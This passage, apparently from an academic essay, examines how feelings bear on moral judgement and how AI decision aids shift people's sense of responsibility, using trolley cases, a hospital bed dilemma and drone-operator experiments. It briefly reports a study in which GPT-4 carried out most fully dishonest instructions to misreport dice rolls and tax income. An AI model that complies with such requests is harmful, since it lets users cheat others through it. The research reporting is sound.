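A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm casts doubt on the first step. Five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can swing them clear by pushing the turntable, but it will then strike and kill a bystander. This is about as close and physical as pushing the man off the bridge, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Greene has conceded that his original definition of a "personal" harm does not work. Berker argues that until someone can say what the feelings respond to, no one can say that it is irrelevant. A critic of utilitarianism could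 also bring the same charge against people who count lives, saying that they ignore the difference between one person and another.

Berker's most important objection is that the argument would be equally strong without mentioning feelings. The argument depends on which features of a situation a judgement responds to, whether the person reaches that judgement by feeling or by calculation. He seems to be right, and his point connects this debate with the tracking condition. The program that sorted huskies from wolves by the snow behind them had no feelings, but it responded to the wrong feature.

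Science still bears on the question, because experiments can reveal what people's judgements respond to. In a 2014 article, Greene cited evidence that juries' death penalty decisions vary with race. Almost everyone agrees that race should make no difference, so the finding counts against those decisions. The footbridge case is less clear. In a 2009 study by Greene's team, people who disapproved of pushing were more likely to doubt that the push would certainly save the five. They were apparently responding partly to the chance of success, which matters on any moral theory.

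### Feelings as learned evaluations

According to the survey *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, since about 2010 many researchers have stopped drawing a sharp line between cognition and emotion and have become more interested in how people learn to make moral judgements. The philosopher Peter Railton bases his defence of moral feelings on this work. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he describes the brain system that produces feelings (the affective system) as a flexible learning system that keeps revising how good or bad each option looks. His example is a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury although her evidence is overwhelming. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience in court, though she could not have said what she had noticed.

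He also responds to the story of Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who sleep together without harm. He argues that they were in effect playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and that someone can sense this without being able to put it into words.

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) adds some evidence from his ethics classes, where students vote anonymously on trolley cases. Greene had proposed that people object to pushing because it uses muscular force against the victim. Railton therefore invented cases in which force and disapproval do not go together, and asked the students whether they would trust a friend less for having acted.

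| Case | What the act involves | Should act | Would trust a friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverting the trolley onto one person | 85% | 18% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man into the trolley's path | 41% | 78% |
| Wave | Waving five people off the track, when a sixth will see the wave and step onto it | 87% | 13% |
| Beckon | Beckoning a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 42% | 79% |
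| Bus | Pushing a man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board a full bus | 70% | 20% |

Beckoning involves no force, yet the students judged it much as they judged pushing. In the bus case, most approved of a violent push, and 41% would trust the friend more. Railton suggests that people quickly imagine the whole situation, including what sort of person could bring herself to act that way, and that their unease reflects what they imagine.

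He acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment. Each question had between 33 and 45 answers, the students saw how the class had voted, and the bus case differs from the footbridge case in many ways. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because if an act would show someone to be callous, we have good reason to be wary of her, but not obviously a reason to let five people die. Singer makes this distinction himself, since he thinks pushing the stranger is right but that we might still decline to praise anyone capable of it.

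Another of Railton's polls is better evidence that feelings can respond to reasons. He asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if this would kill its rider, and 38% said yes. At the next class, two thirds said they had imagined the scene from inside the car. After seeing this result, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. The students had noticed that their first reaction depended on where they had imagined themselves, and many changed it.

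Greene now accepts that learning largely explains such reactions, and says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. But a feeling that was flexible while someone was learning it can be rigid by the time she has to use it. It is reliable only if she learned from cases like the one in front of her and got feedback that matched what she really values. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste. Every meal rewards the rat for eating, so experience strengthens the mistake. He expects moral feelings to serve people fairly well in everyday life within a group, but badly in unusual dilemmas and in disputes between groups with different values.

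By this standard, some of the doctor's feelings are more trustworthy than others. She has seen hundreds of very sick people and usually learned within days how they fared, so her sense that the woman does not look like someone with heart failure is well trained. She has had almost no such feedback on her sense that the man deserves the bed more, because no later event shows her that she chose the wrong person. If she and her colleagues share a prejudice, their approval will reinforce it.

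Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft, argues in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* that people can know some objective moral truths without inferring them from anything else, and that they typically do so through emotions. On her view, an emotion is both a feeling and a way of understanding something, so sympathy or indignation can work rather like perception. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, she and Steinert apply this approach to controversial technologies, where public worry may point to moral considerations that experts' figures leave out, such as whether people accepted a risk voluntarily.

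The comparison with perception is imperfect, because we expect someone to justify her anger but not to justify seeing the colour red. This difference counts against treating emotions as a kind of perception, but it also suggests that emotions respond to reasons. Guidance control requires only that responsiveness, not the objective moral truths Roeser believes in.

### Answering for what one did not choose

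The philosopher Angela Smith argues in her dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, that we can be responsible for attitudes we did not choose, contrary to the common view that responsibility requires choice or voluntary control. On her account, an attitude is ours, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it is connected to our judgements about what is important, so that others can fairly ask us to defend it. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday did not choose to forget, but the friend may reasonably take it as a sign of how much that person cares. By the same reasoning, people can be responsible for what they feel at the sight of a patient, even though they do not choose it, if the feeling reflects such judgements.

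Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends this as a single account of responsibility against David Shoemaker, who finds three different conceptions in ordinary moral practice. Other critics think responsibility requires more control than her account does. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that, on views like hers, a lack of control matters only if it means that an act does not reflect where the person stands on questions of value. He thinks this makes people blameworthy too easily, because someone can have a bad attitude without being to blame for it.

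If Smith is right, the fact that a feeling is quick and unchosen does not excuse it. A doctor who thinks old people matter less, and so passes over the woman calmly, is answerable for that calm. But if the doctor is calm because she has seen only a ranked list, her calm may reflect no judgement about the woman, and it would be unfair to treat it as contempt. She would still have to answer for relying on the list.

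### Psychopathy as a test

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, lack of guilt and, often, impulsive antisocial behaviour. Many people with the disorder reason well and can say that stealing is wrong. Their case therefore tests whether someone can be receptive to moral reasons without feeling moved by them. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires receptivity to at least some moral reasons, but it is unclear whether being able to state them is enough.

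In 1995, the psychologist James Blair interviewed ten psychopathic offenders and ten others about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. The psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction, and they referred to the victim's welfare less often than the others did. Levy argued in 2007 that such people are not fully responsible, because if hurting a person seems to them much like breaking any other rule, their acts cannot express the kind of ill will that justifies moral blame.

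In Blair's study, however, the psychopathic offenders said the conventional offences were wrong even if permitted, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues avoided this problem in 2012 by telling 109 prisoners how many acts on a list most people consider wrong regardless of the rules, then asking them to identify those acts. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, though some components of psychopathy predicted worse answers. This suggests that many psychopathic people know which acts others consider wrong regardless of the rules, but it does not show that they see for themselves why someone's pain is a reason to stop.

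Those who would hold psychopathic people responsible can reply that this makes no difference. On Smith's approach, a man who understands that he is hurting a woman and sees that as no reason to stop has shown how little he thinks her pain matters. She has good reason to resent that, whether or not he could have seen things differently.

Philosophers also disagree about what psychopathic people lack. Lane argues in a graduate dissertation that the deficit is emotional rather than rational, and that nobody can make moral judgements without certain non-rational powers. Kennett had earlier compared psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel, yet care a great deal about acting rightly. She concluded that psychopathic people lack any concern to act on reasons, which would also explain why they are so careless about their own futures.

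Both accounts suggest that feeling is more than noise. If it were only noise, people with less of it should judge and live better, and they don't. People who would push the man off the footbridge tend to have more psychopathic traits, and Railton cites a study in which people became more willing to push as their blood alcohol rose. Berker makes a similar point about patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, many of whom make disastrous decisions in their own lives. It is awkward to use these patients as evidence for Greene's theory and then advise everyone to judge more like them. Still, such people differ from others in more than feeling, and the evidence concerns lasting deficits. It supports the view that people need feelings to learn and care about moral reasons, but it doesn't show that every sound judgement needs a feeling at the time.

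Receptivity probably comes in degrees, so the responsibility of psychopathic offenders probably does too. The doctor's position is different, even if a screen leaves her unmoved, because she has the capacity to respond to the woman's need and merely sees nothing on the screen that would prompt a response.

### A dispassionate advisor

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a decision aid that would gather the relevant facts, ask users for their moral principles and recommend the option that best fits those principles. They modelled it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion and treats like cases alike. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would take its standards from the user, who could reject its advice.

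Suppose the doctor's principle is that a bed should go to the patient it would help most. She is tired, and the man reminds her of her brother. If feelings are mostly noise, the advisor improves her control. It calculates that the bed would help the woman more and recommends her, so the doctor acts on her own considered principle. Without the advisor, she might have given the man the bed because of the resemblance.

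If feelings detect reasons, the same advisor can weaken the doctor's control while making her choices more consistent. At the bedside she might have felt that something was wrong with the heart-failure diagnosis, or that her principle left out the disabled husband who depends on the woman. The advisor has only the record and the principle she typed in. It will make the same recommendation whenever it is given the same entries, so if an entry is wrong or a consideration is missing, it will repeat the mistake. A doctor who consults it first may never look for what the record and the principle leave out.

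The advisor's recommendations would still depend on feeling, because people often discover the principles they give it by recoiling from a particular case. If a doctor states her principles only once, the software will apply whatever she happened to feel strongly about that day. Roeser argues for bringing emotions into the wider decision about which tasks people should delegate to machines and which they should keep.

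Evidence could help decide between the two views of feeling, at least where a feeling concerns facts. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) asked doctors in Belgium to record any gut feeling that a sick child was more seriously ill than the examination suggested. Among 3,369 children whose illness the doctors had assessed as not severe, six later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six, and about 44 of the others. About 4% of the children they felt uneasy about therefore had a serious infection, compared with 0.2% of the whole group. The feeling was usually a false alarm but still carried information that the formal assessment had missed, although six cases are very few. A hospital could run the same test on a decision aid by asking doctors to record their unease about each recommendation before anyone checks the records. If they felt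 uneasy as often about sound recommendations as about faulty ones, that would favour the dispassionate advisor.

Feelings about what is fair or owed are harder to test because there is no answer key. Researchers could give doctors pairs of cases that differ in one respect. Some pairs would differ in something almost everyone thinks relevant, such as how much the bed would help the patient, and others in something almost everyone thinks irrelevant, such as whether the patient resembles a relative of the doctor. The results would support Railton if the doctors' unease followed the relevant differences and faded once they learned that it had an irrelevant cause. If it mainly followed the irrelevant differences, and persisted after the doctors had recognised this, the results would support Singer.

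## How acting through a machine changes guilt and the sense of agency

A feeling can alert the duty doctor to a reason only if she has the feeling. Allocating the bed through a machine might seem less like her own act, so she might expect less guilt and feel less like the cause of the result.

### The moral buffer

The engineer Mary Cummings, whose missile experiment Sharkey cites, uses the term "moral buffer" for an artefact or process, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that allows people to distance themselves ethically from what they do. She applied the idea to weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and extended it to hospitals in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-criticism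 in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is part of the situation rather than the person's mind, and it can make disengagement easier for someone who had no wish to do wrong.

Cummings thinks a buffer works partly through distance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. She reports that 35% refused when the victim was out of sight in another room, and 70% refused when he was close by. A buffer may also make the computer seem to act on its own. Pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight automation, and interviews with 29 computer science students suggested that even people who know computers well hold the machines partly responsible for errors.

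Cummings's hospital example is APACHE, a system that estimates how ill patients are. Its designers recommend it only as something for doctors to consult when they judge whether further treatment would be futile. But Cummings warns that if it is usually right, overworked staff may start to follow it by default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to switch off the life support. She also worries about small details, such as the cheerful cartoon dog that served as the help feature in one program for planning military missions. She thought it might make users feel more detached from the killing they were planning.

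Cummings gives no evidence that doctors using APACHE felt this way. A wall separated Milgram's participants from the victim, and the idea that a screen has a similar effect was a conjecture in 2006. The conjecture is also less obviously true of the duty doctor than of someone who launches a missile from a thousand miles away, because the woman who needs the bed is down the corridor.

### Cheating by delegation

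In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the first main study, 597 American adults each saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

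Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Chooses one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
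| A program that pursues a goal | Sets a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the last three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at nearly the same rates.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to think of themselves as dishonest, which is partly why an honest participant gives up 25 cents. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to put the lie into words, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines in this role "moral proxies", through which people can carry out or disguise questionable acts.

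The 15% honesty rate needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But participants were evidently not choosing at random, because between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the most extreme setting, compared with about a sixth expected by chance. The main findings also held when the team compared the numbers reported. Some participants may have thought "maximize profit" was a legitimate choice because the experimenters had offered it. The team got similar results with different labels on the dial, but this does not entirely rule out that explanation.

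Vague instructions cannot be the whole explanation either, because people who had to state explicit rules were also less honest than people who reported for themselves. The team had not expected this. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule in advance is easier than telling ten lies in a row, whether or not a machine is involved.

The machine itself may matter less than the delegation. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. They asked for some dishonesty in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between the human and the model. In a fourth study, 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine 82.9%, a small but statistically reliable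 difference.

The agents' behavior differed far more than the instructions did. Human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents refused even though they earned a bonus for complying. The team tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Still, someone who acts through another person may be refused. A nurse might object if the doctor asked her to move the woman out of the queue, but a ranking program like the one in the doctor's hospital cannot object.

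These experiments provide little evidence about guilt, although people often cite them for it. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers. Expecting to feel less guilty is a plausible reason why people cheat more through a machine, but the cheating alone does not establish it.

### Giving less and feeling less guilty

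In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. More prosocial participants involved the AI more often than selfish ones did, which counts against the explanation that its users were simply selfish people who would have given less anyway. This pattern fits the idea that people involve an AI to avoid guilt, since a generous person would feel more guilt about keeping the money. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. But because participants chose whether to use the AI, using it may not have caused them to give less. A generous person who felt like keeping more that day might have both turned to the AI and given less.

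People can also become more selfish when they act through another person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber in which people who had to give through an agent tended to choose the agents who would give least, and donations fell. The paper's own main result, however, is that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members together contribute enough. Acting through a machine therefore does not always make people more selfish. The effect may depend on whether the machine helps them avoid an obligation or commit to one.

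The most direct evidence on guilt comes from the first study in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, in which 128 American adults imagined finding a mistake in their favour on a restaurant bill, either from a waitress or in electronic form from an AI system. They were less inclined to report the mistake to the AI than to the waitress, and differences in guilt statistically accounted for the effect. This is weak evidence, since people only said what they would do and the statistical link does not prove that guilt caused the difference.

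The restaurant also differs from the hospital because the customer deals with a machine in place of the person she might wrong, and she may suspect that a waitress would have to make up the missing money herself. Alain Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human, which fits this pattern. The doctor, by contrast, gets help from a machine but decides about two human beings. These experiments provide little evidence on whether advice reduces her guilt towards them.

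### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers have more closely studied a related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, psychologists link it to feelings of responsibility and regret, and some suspect that losing it is one reason operators respond badly when an automated system fails.

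The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel that they caused something, but they may give the answer that makes them look good. Intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues described in 2002, is an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. The delay seems shorter when the key press is voluntary than when the same movement is involuntary, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The participant only judges a length of time, so she has little opportunity to present herself as more or less responsible.

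Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, were the first to use this measure to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, supervised an aircraft in a simulator. When another aircraft appeared on its path, a new heading had to be chosen, set with a scroll wheel and engaged with a button. Participants did all three steps, the last two, only the button press, or none, and the automation did the rest. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

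The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed and the lower people rated their own causal role. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.84, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only four points for each of 13 people, and both measures changed with the level of automation. The effect was absent at the shortest delay. Those who only watched had no button press to time from, so they judged the delay from a light and a sound.

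In the other three arrangements, the participant always pressed the same button, but her sense of agency was weaker when the system had chosen the heading, and weaker still when it had both chosen and set the heading. So clicking to confirm the aid's ranking may feel different to the doctor from clicking to carry out her own choice, even if the bed goes to the same patient.

### Drone operators in Brussels

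The aircraft's path had no moral stakes, but researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have since applied both measures to decisions about life and death. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators watching a radar grid. The grid always showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers, and in two thirds of the trials it also showed an enemy, who would kill five allies if the cadet did not attack. An attack would kill the enemy but might also hit nearby allies, with a risk of 50% for those closest and 10% for those five cells away. With 20 allies at a risk of 20%, an attack would kill four allies on average (20 × 0.2), fewer than the five the enemy would kill. At a risk of 30%, it would kill six.

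Each cadet worked with three kinds of support. In one block, only a ring marked the danger zone. In another, a coloured scale also showed the risk to allies. In a third, the system instead recommended whether to attack, choosing the option with the lower expected losses. After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The averages were 84 with the ring, 72 with the scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both drops from 84 were statistically significant, but the difference between 72 and 59 was not. The cadets therefore felt less responsible even when the system showed the risk without recommending a choice.

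The cadets' decisions did not get worse. They chose the option with the lower expected losses 94% of the time with the ring, 93% with the scale and 96% with the recommendation.

The indirect measure gave a different result. The cadets estimated the delay between confirming their choice and hearing a tone, and their estimates varied with the kind of decision but not with the kind of support. The real delay averaged 500 milliseconds, while the cadets' estimates averaged 381 when an attack put allies at risk and about 354 in the easy trials. This difference would suggest a weaker sense of agency in moral decisions, but the team found that the program may not have distributed the short and long delays evenly between hard and easy trials. This flaw does not affect the comparison between kinds of support, because the program used each delay equally often in each block.

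In the team's second experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets decided whether to attack under three conditions: without help, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. Contrary to the first experiment, intentional binding indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials, as an earlier study by Giovanna Moretto and colleagues would predict. The later result probably deserves more weight, given the flaw in the first experiment, but another laboratory needs to test the question. The AI's advice also influenced what the cadets decided in the difficult trials. Cadets felt less responsible with both AIs, so the drop was not just a reaction to advice that urged them to kill.

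Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, giving 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. On the same scale from −100 to 100, felt responsibility averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. It averaged 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. The effect of time was clearest in morally difficult trials, where felt responsibility fell from 74 to 70 with the shorter limit.

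These differences are statistically reliable but small. Six points is 3% of the scale, and people who had advice still felt largely responsible. Participants gave each rating just after seeing an image of a good or bad outcome, which may have influenced their answers. The team reported that neither time pressure nor advice affected how often participants attacked, although it had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI.

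The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* describes a later experiment in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers with AI assistance were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, a form of automation bias, but time pressure did not make this worse. Participants again felt less responsible when they had the AI's help, especially when time was short, though they seemed to "recalibrate" their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. An obvious error may remind people that the decision is theirs, but this would not have helped the duty doctor, because nothing on her screen showed that the diagnosis was outdated.

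It is also unclear how difficult these moral decisions were. For *Split-Second Decisions*, experienced officers picked out 55 scenarios as morally demanding. Five other officers then judged those, and the team kept 15 in which at least one of the five would attack. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. The team took this as a sign of hesitation, but it may mean that most of the officers thought the right answer was clear.

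Soldiers may not be typical, either. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports that acting on orders weakened the sense of agency in civilians and senior cadets, but not in the other groups tested. Training and rank apparently change how people experience orders, and may also change how they experience a machine's advice. A hospital doctor, who is expected to use her own judgement, could react more or less strongly than a cadet.

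### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied a machine that removes options. They had 274 people oversee a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each, the drone got into difficulty and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. There were six possible actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had at least one failure to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

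People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had played less of a part in causing the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. Even people with one option had some choice, because participants could always reject every action, but participants rarely did so. The refusals in the four groups add up to 50, although Faas and colleagues later give the total as 44. Either figure is less than 2% of all decisions.

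It is less clear whether people shifted responsibility to the machine. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements about the AI did not change between groups, but in their results they report a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. They do not make clear which group held the AI more responsible. Judgements about its developer did not differ significantly.

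The sharp drop at one option contrasts with an earlier experiment described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, where the sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, intermediate with fewer and weakest with one. Both findings may be right, since a sense of agency is not the same as felt responsibility. The difference may also arise because the AI in the drone experiment removed actions that would not have worked, and people may not feel they have less choice when they lose a useless option.

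### Why the two measures diverge

Some of the apparent conflict between intentional binding and felt responsibility comes from comparing different conditions. The Brussels team found that binding was higher for difficult decisions than for easy ones, and that felt responsibility was lower when people decided with an AI than when they decided alone. Someone can feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one and still say she is less responsible when she has had advice.

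The results conflict on how support affects binding. In the French simulator, both binding and felt responsibility fell as the machine did more. In the first Brussels experiment, only felt responsibility fell. Salatino and colleagues suggest that their three kinds of support may have been too similar to affect binding. They also point to research suggesting that the two measures depend on different processes. People rate their responsibility by making a considered judgement about their role, which draws on the social situation, including the fact that a person or machine advised them. Binding depends more on how they plan and carry out the action.

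The machines' roles in the two experiments support this explanation. The autopilot took over parts of the action, first choosing the heading and then setting it. The cadets always looked at the grid, chose, pressed a key and confirmed, whatever support they had, so there was little reason for the link between their key press and the tone to feel weaker. If this is right, intentional binding may detect when a machine takes over steps of a decision but not the influence of advice, which is the more common problem for someone using a decision aid.

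The questions also differed, with Berberian's participants rating how far they had *caused* a manoeuvre and the cadets rating how far they were *responsible* for a decision. A cadet may be certain that he caused an attack and still think that whoever advised him shares the responsibility. The delay he estimated was only between his key press and a tone that had nothing to do with whether anyone died. Binding is harder to fake than a rating, but that alone does not make it the true measure of responsibility.

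### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

Neither measure shows how responsible someone really is, since people in these experiments sometimes felt less responsible even though they had no less control or knowledge. The cadets who saw the coloured scale had the same power to attack or hold back as those who saw only the ring, and they had clearer information about the danger to their allies. Judged by their control and knowledge, they were at least as responsible for their decisions, but they felt less responsible.

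The reverse happened in the drone experiment. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final video, but people with several options still felt responsible for it, presumably because they thought, reasonably but wrongly, that another choice would have saved the drone. The participants who only watched the autopilot steer correctly felt that they had caused very little.

Relying on the aid may excuse the doctor if she had sound reasons to trust it and no reason to doubt the woman's record. Her excuse would be that her reliance was reasonable, which someone else could check by looking at her training and the aid's past performance. Her feelings at the time don't strengthen this excuse, and a colleague who agonised over the decision with the same information would have the same one.

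People who set the dial in the die-roll experiment do not have this excuse. Someone who sets it to "maximize profit" does not know which numbers the program will report, but she can easily work out that it can only earn more than 35 cents by reporting rolls that did not happen. If she avoids thinking about this, she causes her own ignorance, much like a doctor who skips the training session. Köbis takes a similar view in *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He names the user as the first of three layers of responsibility, especially when users knowingly or subtly encourage the machine to behave badly.

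Feeling responsible could still affect what people are responsible for if it makes them more likely to check an AI's advice, as anticipated guilt might. There is little evidence for this so far. In the first Brussels experiment, the cadets felt less responsible, but their choices did not get worse. In the second, the AI changed both their choices and how responsible they felt, but its advice may have changed the choices directly. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary how responsible people feel while keeping the advice the same, and count how often they check it.

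If there is such a link, it does not help a doctor who fails to telephone the woman's daughter. She could have made the call, and she knew that records go out of date. If the ranking made the decision feel less like her own, that would explain why she did not call, but it would not by itself excuse her.

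## How a machine's recommendation changes moral reasoning

A recommendation can change the duty doctor's reasoning even if it doesn't change her feelings. It affects what she notices about the two patients, whether she forms her own view, and what she checks. It may also supply the reasons she later gives the woman's family.

### What the aid shows and hides

Before a decision aid can rank people, someone has to replace a moral question with something a computer can calculate. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists common replacements, such as a predicted cost for need, a score for merit, and a probability for risk.

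In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. The team calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could have compared the scores carefully and never noticed the problem, because they predicted cost accurately.

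The duty doctor's aid replaces the question "who should have the bed?" with "who is more likely to leave hospital alive if given it?" Nothing on the screen prompts her to consider how much the bed would help each patient, how long each has waited, or the woman's disabled husband. Leaving things out can also help, because a patient's race or job is less likely to sway her if the screen does not show it.

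Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when she knowingly confronts a choice that will change her life and that she may not be able to undo. She drifts when she ends up with one alternative through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that someone who accepts a machine's ranked suggestion can appear to be opting when she is drifting. The paper is mainly about choices such as careers and offers an argument rather than evidence, but the description fits a tired doctor confirming a ranking rather well.

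### Judging before or after the advice

In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people form their own view before seeing an AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others first had to record a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them less open to good advice.

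Wolff's (2026) dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, reports four studies of moral advice from AI and from humans. In the last study, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Their decisions were much less stable when the advice opposed their first choice, especially for everyday decisions and for consequence-based judgements in dilemmas about sacrificing someone.

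### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias means following a machine instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it takes at least two forms. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999, in a simulated flight task with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants using the aid made errors of omission, missing events it did not point out, and errors of commission, following it when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Those without it did better at monitoring.

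The doctor's mistake looks like an error of omission, since the aid gave no warning about the old diagnosis and she did not look for one. If she had noticed at the bedside that the woman showed no sign of heart failure but followed the ranking anyway, it would have been an error of commission.

Following a machine is not always a bias, because the machine may be the better judge. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person gets such questions right with probability q, the machine does so with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the person is right is

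q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 90% of the time, she has only a 22% chance of being right, so she should normally defer to the machine. If the machine is only guessing and is right 50% of the time, her chance is still 72% and she should ignore it. Her trust is justified when she has good grounds for thinking that the machine is more accurate than she is in cases like this one, and when she would trust it less if it did worse. Even a very accurate machine deserves less trust when she knows something it does not, such as what a patient's daughter said on the telephone.

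This calculation covers only questions with a right answer that someone can eventually check. An excellent record of predicting who survives does not give the doctor grounds to trust the aid on whether survival should outweigh waiting time.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to random advice from a robot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then gave its assessment, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's assessments were random.

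When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, 72% of initial answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. It led to worse decisions, but it is less clear that it was unreasonable. The participants were unsure of their memory, never learned whether they had been right, and in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them in half of the 12 trials. But even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree in at least half of the trials with about one in six people who were right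 72% of the time. The experiments show most clearly that people will trust a machine on a matter of life and death with no evidence that it is reliable. They do not show that people trust machines more than humans, because nobody received a human's advice. They also concern memory more than morality, since the participants presumably already thought that they should spare civilians.

### How far advice moves people

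Psychologists often measure the influence of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

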